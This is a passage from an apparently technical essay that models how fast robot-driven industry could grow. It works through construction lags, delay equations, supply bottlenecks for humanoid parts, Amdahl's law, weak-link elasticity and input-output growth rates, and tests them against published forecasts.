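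The 2025 anchor already looks a little low. The fitted curve adds about 24,000 humanoids in its first year and 45,000 in its second, but manufacturers shipped between 19,100 and more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026 alone, depending on who counted.

Zaccone and colleagues also ran 4,096 combinations of assumptions to find how large r must be for humanoids to equal people by 2100. The median was 0.18 new robots a year per robot, and 95% of the results lay between 0.095 and 0.34. The robots' service life, which they varied from 5 to 20 years, had the most influence on the result, and the two anchors had the least. This is consistent with the dates being sensitive to the anchors, because a small change in growth over 50 years offsets a large difference in the starting stock.

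They call the condition that r exceed 1/L their most robust result. It is robust because it follows from arithmetic, since a stock without outside additions grows only if it gains more than it loses. The condition is useful because it shows what to measure, such as how long robots last and how much of the work of making robots is done by other robots. It also gives a way to compare scenarios. By the same formula as before, a robot economy that doubles yearly on its own needs an r of 0.89 if robots last five years. That is five times the median for reaching parity by 2100, and means each robot contributes to about four and a half others before it wears out.

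The model has two gaps that matter for a build-out chain. It uses a single number, r, for mining, power, chips and assembly, so a shortage in any one of them doesn't show up. It also assumes that the robots' work turns into new robots at once, with no time for building factories, so it overstates how fast growth would be.

The production formula can also give annual production, which the fitted curve leaves out. The curve puts the number of humanoids in 2050 at a billion, growing about 10% a year. If they last eight years, a replacement cycle that Morgan Stanley uses, factories have to make about 220 million a year, more than half of them replacements.

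### Using a stockpile twice

Stockpiles help a chain through its early years, but it is easy to count the same stockpile again every year. Suppose the chain in the first table gets 3,000 tonnes of copper a year from its mine and has a stockpile of 5,000 tonnes at the start of year 2. Each robot needs 20 kilograms of copper.

| Year | Copper needed | From the mine | From the stockpile | Left in the stockpile | Robots possible |
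|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 t | 3,000 t | 1,000 t | 4,000 t | 200,000 |
| 3 | 8,000 t | 3,000 t | 4,000 t | 0 | 350,000 |
| 4 | 16,000 t | 3,000 t | 0 | 0 | 150,000 |

If the spreadsheet lists 5,000 tonnes as available each year, year 3 has exactly the 8,000 tonnes it needs, but year 4 seems to have enough copper for 400,000 robots when it has enough for only 150,000. The remedy is to give the stockpile its own stock equation, carry what is left into the next year, and never let it fall below zero.

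A scenario can also double-count robots' working time. If 1.5 million of the 2.7 million robots in year 5 are running mines and factories, only 1.2 million are free to build new ones.

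## How construction time limits the growth of self-reproducing industry

Even an industry with plenty of robots to build new mines has to wait for the mines to open. *The Industrial Explosion*, a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, puts the first doublings at roughly a year each. A reader objected in the comments that mines are too slow for this, because exploration takes over a decade, followed by 1.8 years of planning and permits and 2.6 years of construction. Davidson replied that a three-year construction time doesn't mean that doubling takes three years. The number of robots could double every year while the number of mines grew eightfold in each three-year construction cycle. Mining would take a larger share of the robots' labour, but mines cost much less than the rest of industry.

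### Seven mines under construction for each one in operation

Davidson's arithmetic is right. If mine capacity doubles every year, it is eight times as large after three years. Every mine that will open in those three years must already be under construction, so there are always seven in progress for each one in operation. In general,

capacity under construction / capacity in operation = e^(gT) − 1,

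where T is the construction time. If the reader's 1.8 years of planning and permits count as well, T is 4.4 years and the ratio rises from 7 to 20.

In an economy that grows by 3.5% a year, the same three-year mines give a ratio of only 0.11. Davidson also argues in the thread that raw materials have never held back growth before, so a sceptic has to explain why they would start now. Construction time is a possible explanation, which weakens the argument. Waiting for construction holds back growth much more when growth is fast, and past growth was too slow to test this effect.

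Whether an industry can support seven unfinished mines for each working one depends on how much of its capital is in mines. If builders spread the work evenly over three years, the seven mines need 7/3, or 2.33, mines' worth of work a year. Without a construction delay, doubling every year would need 0.69 mines' worth. The table shows how this affects the whole industry if the rest of its capital has no construction delay.

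| Share of capital that takes three years to build | Yearly output needed per unit of capital, for yearly doubling | Increase due to the delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | – |
| 2% | 0.73 | 5% |
| 10% | 0.86 | 24% |
| 30% | 1.19 | 71% |
| All | 2.33 | 237% |

Binder's technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) allows a test of this with real industries, because it raises the capital that each kind of mine needs and recalculates how fast a fully automated economy could grow. The doubling time starts at 10.6 months, and at that speed three years of construction has about the same effect as a fourfold rise in the capital a mine needs. Even a tenfold rise for copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines lengthens the doubling time only to 10.8 months. A fivefold rise lengthens it to about 12 months when applied to all mining except oil and gas, and to 14 months when applied to oil and gas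 alone. Davidson's reply therefore holds up well for metals, but less well if new fuel supplies also take years to build.

The reply also depends on good forecasts. The owners must order mines for eight times today's demand. If the industry doubles every 18 months instead of every year, demand only quadruples, and half the mine capacity stands idle when it opens. The reader pointed out that commodity markets already go through booms and busts on these timescales. An AI that planned the whole chain would at least know what the mines' customers intended to build, which an independent mining company does not.

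Newly ordered mines produce nothing for the first three years, so all the metal has to come from existing mines, projects already under way and other users. This may be enough for a robot industry that starts small. Twelve million humanoids a year with 20 kilograms of copper each would need 240,000 tonnes, about 1% of the 23 million tonnes the world mines a year. Three doublings would raise that share to 8%. Robot makers could probably outbid other buyers for that much copper, although their factories and power lines would need copper as well.

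An industry that starts as large as today's whole economy has no such reserve. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts all the copper ever mined at about 800 million tonnes, nearly all of it still in use. Duplicating everything that contains copper would take 35 years of production at the present rate. Replacing copper with aluminium would help, but a scenario in which the entire world economy doubles in its first year still needs a source of metal that doesn't exist yet. The critic is right about this starting period, though slow mine construction doesn't rule out yearly doubling later.

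### When everything has to wait

Mines are a small part of the capital. The delay matters much more if it applies to the whole industry, because the industry then needs the delayed output to grow at all.

Let K be the stock of capital and a the yearly output per unit of capital. Suppose the industry reinvests all its output, nothing wears out, and resources start to produce τ years after the industry commits them. The capital that starts work today then comes from the output of τ years ago:

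dK/dt = aK(t − τ).

If K grows steadily at a rate g, it was smaller τ years ago by a factor of e^(−gτ). So

g = a e^(−gτ).

Here g appears on both sides. Multiplying both sides by τe^(gτ) gives gτ e^(gτ) = aτ, which has the form w e^w = x. The Lambert function, W(x), is defined as the w that solves this equation for a positive x. The growth rate is therefore

g = W(aτ)/τ.

Most spreadsheets have no Lambert function, but you can find g by repeated guessing. Each guess for g goes into a e^(−gτ), and the result becomes the next guess. With a = 1 and τ = 1, starting from 0.5 gives 0.61, then 0.55, then 0.58, and eventually 0.567. If gτ is more than 1, the guesses keep swinging between too high and too low without settling, and averaging each result with the previous guess helps.

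*Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025), a survey of mathematical methods, traces the model to the economist Michał Kalecki in 1935. It notes that g can be read both as the highest rate at which the economy can grow and as its real interest rate. This helps answer another objection from the critic of *The Industrial Explosion*, who asked how anyone would finance new mines if AI made interest rates soar. When industry doubles every year, a dollar spent on a mine three years before it opens has to bring back eight dollars, because it could have become eight dollars elsewhere. This is the cost of the delay expressed as interest, so a checker who has already included the delay would count it twice by adding high interest rates as a second obstacle.

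The table gives doubling times in years for three levels of productivity.

| Lag (τ) | a = 1 per year | a = 2 per year | a = 10 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 6 months | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| 1 year | 1.22 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| 3 years | 1.98 | 1.45 | 0.84 |

Even if every piece of capital has a three-year lag, an industry with a = 1 doubles in two years, and one with a = 10 doubles in ten months. So Davidson's point that the doubling time can be shorter than the construction time applies to a whole industry as well as to its mines. But the required productivity rises quickly as the doubling time gets shorter.

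How much the industry gains from better productivity depends on gτ. A 1% increase in a raises g by 1/(1 + gτ) percent. If the lag is short compared with the doubling time, growth rises almost as fast as productivity, and there is a handy approximation:

g ≈ 1 / (1/a + τ).

The growth rate is approximately 1 divided by the sum of the payback time, 1/a, and the lag. With a payback time of one year and a lag of three months, this gives 0.80 per year, compared with an exact value of 0.82.

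When the growth rate times the construction lag (gτ) reaches 1, a 1% rise in productivity raises the growth rate by only about 0.5%. An industry that doubles every year reaches this point at a lag of 1.4 years. With longer lags, productivity gains raise growth even less. In the bottom row of the table, a tenfold rise in productivity makes growth only 2.4 times as fast.

In *An age structured demographic theory of technological change*, Mercure (2013) derives nearly the same equation for a single expanding industry and describes where each case occurs. Vehicles are ready to use when they leave the factory, so the growth of a car industry depends mainly on how much it reinvests. A company that builds power plants may have to wait years for its projects to finish and earn money before it can expand again. Mercure adds that these limits apply only if customers buy everything the industry can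 make. If demand grows more slowly than the industry could, it sets the industry's growth rate.

### Why the lag is about half the construction time

The τ in these formulas is the construction lag, the average time resources sit in unfinished capacity before it starts producing. It is usually shorter than the construction time, because builders don't use all the materials on the first day. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of a factory that takes six months to build. The first materials sit for six months and the last for almost no time, so the average is about three months. The rule is to set τ to half the construction time.

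The rule is an approximation, and it is possible to check it. If builders spread the work evenly over T years, each project absorbs 1/T of its cost per year. An industry with a yearly output of aK can then keep aT times its existing capacity under construction. All of that is in operation T years later, so the stock has grown by a factor of 1 + aT, and

g = ln(1 + aT)/T.

The table compares the resulting doubling times, in years, for a = 1.

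| Construction time | All resources committed at the start | Half-duration rule | Evenly spread work, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 year | 1.22 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 3 years | 1.98 | 1.43 | 1.50 |
| 6 years | 2.90 | 1.98 | 2.14 |

The rule works well for factories but is somewhat optimistic for projects that take many years, because in a fast-growing industry the growth lost by committing some resources early exceeds the growth saved by committing others late.

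The lag also depends on when the money is spent. It is less than half the construction time if the most expensive machines arrive last, and more than half if the builders have to pay for most of the project at the start. The full commissioning time is added to the lag, because by then nearly all the equipment is in place and none of it is producing. With even spending, a factory that takes a year to build and four months to commission has a lag of about ten months.

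Time in a queue adds almost nothing to the construction lag, because an order waiting its turn ties up almost no resources. A transformer that takes three months to make after two years in a queue has a lead time of 27 months but a construction lag of only about six weeks. The whole 27 months still belongs on the critical path, and the buyer still has to order for demand two years ahead. Using lead times as lags in the growth formula therefore makes growth look too slow, while using construction lags to date the first delivery puts it too early.

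### Testing Forethought's estimates

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling times in two ways, both of which assume today's physical technology and cheap AI that does the thinking at about the level of top human experts. Neither method uses a delay equation, but the formulas above can show whether the results would still hold with one.

The method Forethought trusts more compares the yearly output of US manufacturing with its physical capital, a ratio of 0.48. This gives Forethought's figure of two years, but that is a payback time. The doubling time would be 1.4 years if new machines started work immediately. However, *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* cites data from a sample of companies in which installing a new facility took about two years on average, in booms and recessions alike. With a = 0.48 and T = 2, the exact formula gives a doubling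 time of 2.1 years. Forethought's figure is about right because treating a payback time as a doubling time makes it too long by about as much as leaving out construction time makes it too short.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year estimate. It ignores human labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital, so it is too short. They expect round-the-clock operation to more than make up for this, and they also expect AI to run factories much better than people do. Elsewhere in the note, they estimate that better-directed workers and better-run firms could together raise output sixfold. According to a footnote in Forethought's post, they consider a sixfold cut in the doubling time too aggressive because factories are hard to build quickly, so they use a factor of two to four instead.

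The delay formula supports that choice. If a rises sixfold, to 2.9, and factories still take two years to build, the doubling time falls from 2.1 years to 0.72, a factor of 2.8. This agrees with their conclusion of "roughly 1 year or less". The sixfold gain is much less certain than the formula. It is based on differences between average and top workers and firms today, and top firms may be more productive partly because they have better equipment, which AI could not supply at once.

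The other method starts from a humanoid robot's five-month payback time and adds the cost of new factories. The rent included in today's robot price spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If it has to be recovered within a single doubling time, that part of the price becomes ten times as large with yearly doubling and five times as large with a doubling every two years. Forethought doesn't specify how much of the price this affects. The doubling time at which a robot just covers its cost works out to 1.1 years if factory costs are a fifth of the price and 2.0 years if they are all of it, which matches the note's range of one to two years. The final reduction to about a year or less assumes that half of today's cost of making a robot is for human thinking, which cheap AI would replace.

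They also rule out five months for a less convincing reason, which is that companies would have to build new factories in weeks to double the number of robots in that time. Davidson's own reply about mines shows why this doesn't follow. With a five-month payback time (a = 2.4) and factories that take a year to build, the formula gives a doubling time of 6.8 months. In this method, the cost of the factories slows growth more than the time it takes to build them.

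Both methods assume that the industry reinvests everything it makes. Davidson acknowledges in the comments on Forethought's note that people today reinvest only about 20% of output and consume the rest, and that doubling would take five times as long if this continued. With construction time included, the difference is smaller. Taking the sixfold productivity gain and two-year factories again, cutting reinvestment from 100% to 20% lengthens the doubling time from 0.72 years to 1.8, a factor of 2.5, because a delay costs less when growth is slower. (Wear would increase the factor, since replacing old machines would take a larger share of the smaller investment.)

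Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods. In the main text, they estimate that the first doublings would take "on the order of a year", but in the appendix they conclude "on the order of a few years". They also cite solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, whose numbers doubled about every two years when demand was high. These are useful precedents for a single product, but each industry could buy its machines and materials from a much larger economy. Forethought guesses that raw materials won't limit growth, and calls this an important question for further research.

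A checker who uses the one-year estimate should state its assumptions about reinvestment, productivity and construction time, because changing any one of them within a reasonable range can change the estimate by a factor of two.

### Faster growth needs faster construction

Forethought expects growth to speed up as robot makers gain experience, because robots that are twice as easy to make would multiply twice as fast. Based on how costs fell in other industries, it estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled.

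With a construction lag, doubling productivity halves the doubling time only if the lag also halves. An industry with productivity a = 1 and a lag of one year doubles every 1.22 years. If its productivity doubles and its lag stays the same, the doubling time falls to 0.81 years. Two more doublings of productivity reduce it to 0.58 and then 0.43 years. Growth is then 2.8 times as fast as at the start, although productivity is eight times as high. If the lag had also fallen to an eighth of a year, growth would be eight times as fast.

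Construction time matters most for the note's claim that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. An industry with a six-month construction lag that doubled every week would need a yearly output of more than two billion times its own capital. No gain in productivity could plausibly achieve that, so a scenario with weekly doubling needs machines that take days to build. Davidson and Hadshar expect machines to become much smaller at that stage, and smaller machines may well be quicker to make. A scenario that relies on such fast doubling should give construction times for the small machines and for the mines and power plants that supply them.

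## How fast growth in several steps hides one slow step

A step that grows more slowly than the others can go unnoticed for years, because it doesn't affect output until it becomes the scarcest input. A long construction time is easier to notice because it appears in the project records.

When a product needs its inputs in fixed proportions, output is limited by the input whose capacity supports the fewest finished units. For example, a humanoid robot designed for six planetary reducers needs all six and can't use a seventh.

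An input with large headroom does not limit output today, so output grows as fast as orders and new factories allow. But if the input's supply grows more slowly than output, its headroom shrinks every year. Once the headroom is gone, output can grow only as fast as the input.

### When the lines cross

Suppose output grows at a rate g_fast and the capacity ceiling set by an input grows at a lower rate, g_slow. After t years the headroom has shrunk by a factor of e^((g_fast − g_slow)t). It reaches 1, which means that output has hit the ceiling, when

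t = ln(headroom) / (g_fast − g_slow).

This is the crossover time. For humanoids, production starts at the 16,000 made in 2025 and doubles every six months. The supply of reducers starts at enough for 500,000 humanoids, the ceiling from Denain and Rivière's count of parts. Suppose that supply doubles every two years, slightly faster than the fourfold growth by 2030 that they expect as a minimum.

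The headroom is 31, and its natural logarithm is 3.44. The growth rates are 0.693 / 0.5 = 1.386 and 0.693 / 2 = 0.347. Dividing 3.44 by the difference between the rates, 1.04, gives a crossover time of 3.3 years.

| Year | Humanoids on the trend | Ceiling from reducers | Humanoids made | Share of reducers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,000 | 500,000 | 16,000 | 3% |
| 1 | 64,000 | 707,000 | 64,000 | 9% |
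| 2 | 256,000 | 1 million | 256,000 | 26% |
| 3 | 1.02 million | 1.41 million | 1.02 million | 72% |
| 4 | 4.1 million | 2 million | 2 million | 100% |
| 5 | 16.4 million | 2.8 million | 2.8 million | 100% |
| 6 | 65.5 million | 4 million | 4 million | 100% |

By year 6 the trend is 16 times too high. Yet in year 3, someone who looked only at humanoid production would see three years of steady growth, with output quadrupling each year. The warning sign is the share of reducers in use, shown in the last column. It doubles every eight months, so half the world's supply is still free eight months before it runs out.

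Averaging the steps' growth rates also hides the slow step. If nine steps of a chain double every six months and the tenth doubles every two years, the average growth rate still gives a doubling time of six and a half months.

Headroom enters the formula only through its logarithm, so even a large error in it moves the date little. At these growth rates, halving the headroom brings the crossover forward by eight months. If other buyers keep three quarters of the reducers, the crossover comes after 2.0 years instead of 3.3. The disagreement over how many humanoids manufacturers shipped in the first half of 2026 also has only a limited effect on the date. The counts imply yearly rates of 38,000 to 80,000, and the trend gives 45,000 for those months. The trend puts the crossover in October 2028, the highest count moves it to April 2028, and the lowest moves it to December 2028.

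Errors in the growth rates change the crossover date more. If humanoid production doubled every nine months instead of every six, the crossover would come after six years.

Denain and Rivière think the supply of reducers could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 after a jump in demand. The table shows the effect of that growth, counting 2030 as year 5. In the last two rows, the whole expansion happens at once. No factory builder could do this, but these rows show how much the timing matters.

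| Supply of reducers | Lines cross after | Humanoids made in year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | 3.3 years | 4 million |
| Grows tenfold over five years | 3.7 years | 8 million |
| Grows thirtyfold over five years | 4.9 years | 30 million |
| Grows tenfold at once, then doubles every two years | 5.5 years | 40 million |
| Grows thirtyfold at once, then doubles every two years | 6.6 years | 65 million |

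A tenfold expansion over five years doubles output in year 6 but postpones the crossover by only five months. Even the thirtyfold expansion, about one doubling a year, falls behind a product that doubles every six months.

### How the bottleneck moves

The larger numbers in that table are too optimistic because they were calculated as if nothing else runs out. The next table adds three inputs. The present supplies come from Denain and Rivière's figures, but the growth rates are invented.

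| Input | Humanoids a year from present supply | Headroom | Supply doubles every | Limits output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 31 | 2 years | From year 3.3 to 5.3 |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 78 | 4 years | From year 5.3 to 12.3 |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 281 | 10 years | From year 12.3 |
| Cameras | 1.4 billion | 87,500 | 10 years | Never |

The crossover formula also gives the time until one bottleneck replaces another, using the ratio of the two ceilings instead of the headroom. The ceiling for torque sensors starts at 2.5 times the ceiling for reducers, and their growth rates differ by 0.173 per year, so torque sensors become the bottleneck after ln(2.5) / 0.173 = 5.3 years.

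Output in this chain doubles every six months until it reaches 1.6 million, then every two years until 3.1 million, every four years until 10.6 million, and every ten years after that. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, each ceiling is a straight line and output follows whichever line is lowest. Its growth therefore slows at each change of bottleneck, and it can speed up again only if the supply of the limiting input does. (Continuing the original trend to year 12 would give 268 billion humanoids a year, more than 30 for every person alive.)

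Now suppose reducers are unlimited from the start. Output stays on the trend until year 3.6, when torque sensors run out, and at that point it is 34% higher than it would have been with the reducer shortage. The advantage then shrinks to zero by year 5.3, because by then torque sensors would have limited output anyway. A scenario that explains in detail how AI overcomes the most obvious shortage may therefore justify very little extra growth.

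Ranking inputs by headroom can also misidentify which one will limit production first. If reducer makers doubled their output every year, torque sensors would run out first despite having more than twice as much headroom as reducers, and reducers would never limit production in this chain. A checker has to calculate a crossover time for every input and take the earliest.

### Amdahl's law

A similar limit applies to the time a job takes. If a share s of the original time can't be shortened and the rest goes k times as fast, then

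speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

Suppose nine tenths of the time a process takes goes to steps that can be sped up, and one tenth goes to a step that can't. Making the faster steps 10 times as fast makes the whole process 5.3 times as fast, and making them 100 times as fast makes it 9.2 times as fast. Even if those steps took no time, the whole process would be only 10 times as fast.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after an argument about machines with many processors in Amdahl's *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967). According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), Amdahl estimated that about 40% of the instructions in real programs had to run one after another. He thought programmers might halve that share but were unlikely ever to cut it by two-thirds, and concluded that the maximum speed-up was between five and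 seven times.

The earlier example of a robot made with metal from a new mine had a critical path of 36 months, eight of them fixed. However much labour the owners have, they can't make it more than 4.5 times as fast. By the same law, the fivefold speed-up that *AI 2027* assumes is possible only if less than a fifth of the original time was fixed.

Amdahl's law limits how soon one job finishes. Programmers later gave parallel computers larger problems, in which the sequential part took a smaller share of the time, and so got much more out of the machines than Amdahl's figures suggest. Similarly, a hundred crews can build a hundred factories at once, even though they can't finish one factory a hundred times sooner. The law therefore limits the date of the first delivery much more than the number of factories that open on that date.

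### Weak links in a whole economy

Fixed proportions are an extreme case, since firms can often use less of an input that becomes expensive. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose reducers double in price relative to the other parts, and designers respond by using 20% fewer of them per robot. Then σ is ln(1/0.8) / ln(2), or about 0.32.

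If σ is zero, inputs are used in fixed proportions and the scarcest one limits output. If σ is 1 or more, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of another. If σ is between zero and 1, extra amounts of one input help less and less, and even an infinite amount raises output only to a finite level.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this to the tasks that make up the American economy. They call the tasks "weak links" because they put σ below 1, so that every task is essential. In one exercise, machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while the output of the others stays the same. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs, total output is multiplied by

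(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work, a third of the economy | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nine tenths of the economy | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

With σ at 0.5, the formula is exactly Amdahl's law. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the predicted gain is smaller, and infinite productivity in all cognitive work would be worth less than a fifth of GDP.

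They base that value on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, including one that found an average of 0.3 across many earlier estimates. They also point out that computing power has grown enormously, while the share of income that American businesses spend on it fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computers could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen as computers became cheaper.

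Jones and Tonetti also ask what would have happened if machines had taken over no more tasks from people after 1950 but had kept improving at the tasks they already did. In their March 2026 draft, they estimate that private businesses would have lost 87% of their growth in total factor productivity (the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour don't explain) between 1950 and 2023. Most of the growth therefore came from giving machines more of the tasks. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, but better machines help less and less when the other tasks stay the same.

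The direction of this result seems more reliable than the 87% figure. The figure ranges from 57% if σ is 0.1 to 134% if σ is 0.5, and a loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in their January draft, so 134% was their main estimate two months earlier. The result also depends on ChatGPT, which listed the tasks and estimated when machines began to do each one. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT's estimates imply, the 3.6 percentage points fall to 0.1, and almost none of the loss remains certain.

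Jones and Tonetti simulate future growth in an economy where automation produces new ideas and new ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

The slower simulation also contains a hidden slow step. In one version, machines eventually do every task and growth explodes. In another, people always have to do 3% of the tasks, and growth ends up at about 0.5% a year. The two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth data in that period whether the last 3% could be automated.

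### Can the economy get around its weak links?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint. But some of the disagreement is about what happens to the people and machines that automation frees.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the same type of model. With σ at 0.5 and nine tenths of tasks automated, they calculate that output grows a hundredfold, where the table above has tenfold. The extra factor of ten arises because they move all the freed resources to the remaining tenth of tasks, which then has ten times as much to work with. Jones and Tonetti's formula leaves the remaining tasks as they were. (Their full simulation does let labour move.)

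For a build-out chain, the right number depends on whether the freed resources can do the remaining work. Robots that have finished building a factory can mine copper, so a labour shortage in the mines should shrink quickly. But robots can't replace a missing torque sensor or grant a permit, however many there are.

A scarce input also becomes expensive, which attracts investment. Suppose a robot needs ten scarce reducers and is worth $50,000 more to its buyer than everything else in it costs. The robot maker can then pay up to $5,000 for each reducer, which gives anyone who can make them a strong reason to build a factory. This investment raises g_slow in the formula.

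But the price may rise too late. With the figures above, half the reducers are still unused eight months before the crossover, while a new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to build. If the reducer makers start building only when the shortage begins, and need a year, humanoid output will have fallen to about a third of its trend by the time they finish. Buyers who foresee the shortage can avoid this by ordering early, if they trust their forecasts enough to pay for factories that aren't needed yet.

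Designers can also respond by using fewer reducers per robot. Halving the number once doubles the ceiling and postpones the crossover by eight months, but doesn't change the growth that follows. If designers could halve the number again every two years, the ceiling would double every year and the crossover would come after 5 years instead of 3.3. They couldn't keep this up for long, because a robot has only so many joints. Where possible, eliminating the part altogether works better.

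Jones and Tonetti's model allows for some of this. Their σ applies while the division of tasks between people and machines stays fixed, and they note that substitution is easier once tasks can move between them. An elasticity of 0.3 may therefore describe a sudden shortage well but be too low over ten years.

Tom Davidson, co-author of *The Industrial Explosion*, and three economists make a broader argument in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In their model of several research fields, progress in one field makes the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors produces a singularity (infinite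 growth on paper) within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if tasks are automated fast enough.

Jones and Tonetti describe a similar condition. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that growth can accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth explodes only when the last weak links disappear.

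Erdil and Besiroglu's model shows why the last stages of automation matter so much. Suppose machines take over a further 10% of the original tasks each year, and the freed resources move to the remaining tasks. With σ at 0.5, output grows by 23% in the first year, 44% in the fifth and 300% in the ninth. These figures are too high because they assume unlimited machine output on every automated task, but growth would still be concentrated in the last years if machine output were limited.

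Much of the dispute is therefore about speed. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor quotes 13% growth by 2040 for Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, apparently from a later draft, but expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come earlier than they assume. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of economic models of AI that can do essentially all work, find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth even without automating research. But assuming full automation doesn't justify dismissing every bottleneck, because it removes only the tasks that need people, and the chain may still be short of reducers or copper.

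Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that some combinations of assumptions prevent explosive growth. If a quarter of tasks stay unautomated and σ is a third, their formula gives an eightfold rise in output, which is only about 7% a year when spread over 30 years.

### What would settle the question for one input

An average elasticity for the American economy can't show whether reducers or torque sensors will delay a particular chain. Several things are easier to find out about a single input.

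The most useful evidence is how fast supply has grown when buyers were desperate for it, and Denain and Rivière collected examples. American production of synthetic rubber went from almost no growth to multiplying by 4.65 a year in the Second World War, although the industry took four years to build. American and European production of artillery shells went from almost no growth to multiplying by 1.7 a year after the invasion of Ukraine. If the supply of reducers could grow as fast as wartime rubber from the start, demand from humanoids that quadruple every year would never catch up with it. If it grew as fast as artillery shells, demand would catch up after four years. Governments backed both industries, so urgency alone doesn't guarantee fast growth.

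New supply arrives in time only if its lead time is shorter than the warning time, which is how long before the crossover the coming shortage becomes obvious enough for someone to pay for new capacity. For the reducers above, the warning time is eight months if buyers notice when half the supply is in use, and 16 months if they notice at a quarter. A factory that takes a year to build would be ready in time only if buyers notice at a quarter. A mine that takes five years would be late either way, so its owners would have to act on a forecast.

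Spending on the input shows how easily designers can replace it. When the input becomes more expensive, its share of the cost of a robot rises if σ is below 1, meaning designers have not found a good substitute, and falls if they have found one. The data must cover enough time for designers to bring out new models, because almost any part looks irreplaceable for the first few months.

Some inputs can't grow, whatever the price. In that case g_slow is zero, and the crossover time is ln(headroom) / g_fast. Erdil and Besiroglu give two examples, land and sunlight. Towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which gives a headroom of about 67. The solar energy reaching the Earth is about a thousand times what people use. They argue that such limits leave plenty of room for explosive growth, which they define as 30% a year.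 If neither input is used more efficiently, the land lasts 16 years at that rate and the sunlight 26. If the economy doubled every year instead, the land would last six years and the sunlight ten.

When the evidence is unclear, a checker can calculate the crossover twice, first with the input's recent growth and then with the fastest growth of any comparable industry. If the crossover falls after the end of the scenario both times, the dispute about weak links doesn't matter for that input. If it falls within the scenario even with the fastest growth, the scenario needs a substitute for the input or a reason to expect its industry to grow faster than any comparable one has. Reducers for humanoids fall between these two cases. Their supply would fall short within about four years if it grew like artillery-shell production, but never if it grew like synthetic-rubber production. A scenario that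 needs tens of millions of humanoids a year by the early 2030s should therefore specify which of these the reducer industry will resemble and when its owners will start to build.

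## The growth limit of a whole economy, from input-output tables

Steel mills need electricity, power plants need machines, and machine makers need steel. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other, so they can be used to calculate how fast the whole group can expand. Tracing one input at a time doesn't show this.

### The balance between sectors

Let x be the list of what each sector produces in a year. If all sectors grow together at a rate g, then

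x = Ax + gBx + Dx + c.

The terms on the right are the places where output can go:

- Ax is what production uses up, such as the electricity that a smelter consumes. The table A gives the amount of each input per unit of each output.
- gBx is new capital. The table B gives the stock of machines and buildings tied up per unit of yearly output, and a sector growing at g has to add g times its stock each year.
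- Dx replaces capital that wears out.
- c is what people consume.

If c is zero, all output goes back into production. The balanced growth rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate, is then the largest g for which the equation has a solution without negative outputs.

An economy with two sectors is small enough to solve by hand. One sector makes capital goods and the other makes energy. A unit of capital goods uses 0.3 units of energy, and a unit of energy uses 0.1 units of energy. Producing one unit a year ties up 1 unit of capital in the capital-goods sector and 3 in the energy sector. Nothing wears out. With m for the yearly output of capital goods and e for that of energy,

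e = 0.3m + 0.1e

m = g(m + 3e).

The first line gives e = m/3. Putting that into the second gives m = 2gm, so g is 0.5 and the economy doubles in 1.4 years. If energy were free, the second line would be m = gm, and g would be 1.

We can also get this result by adding up all the capital needed to produce one unit of capital goods. The factory that makes it accounts for one unit of capital. Production also uses a third of a unit of energy, and each unit of energy requires 3 units of capital in power plants, which adds another unit. The total is 2, and g is 1 divided by that total, or 1/2. The table shows how various changes affect the result.

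| Change to the two-sector economy | g | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Energy is free | 1.00 | 8 months |
| Power plants need half as much capital | 0.67 | 1 year |
| A tenth of all capital wears out each year | 0.40 | 1.7 years |
| People take a fifth of the capital goods | 0.40 | 1.7 years |
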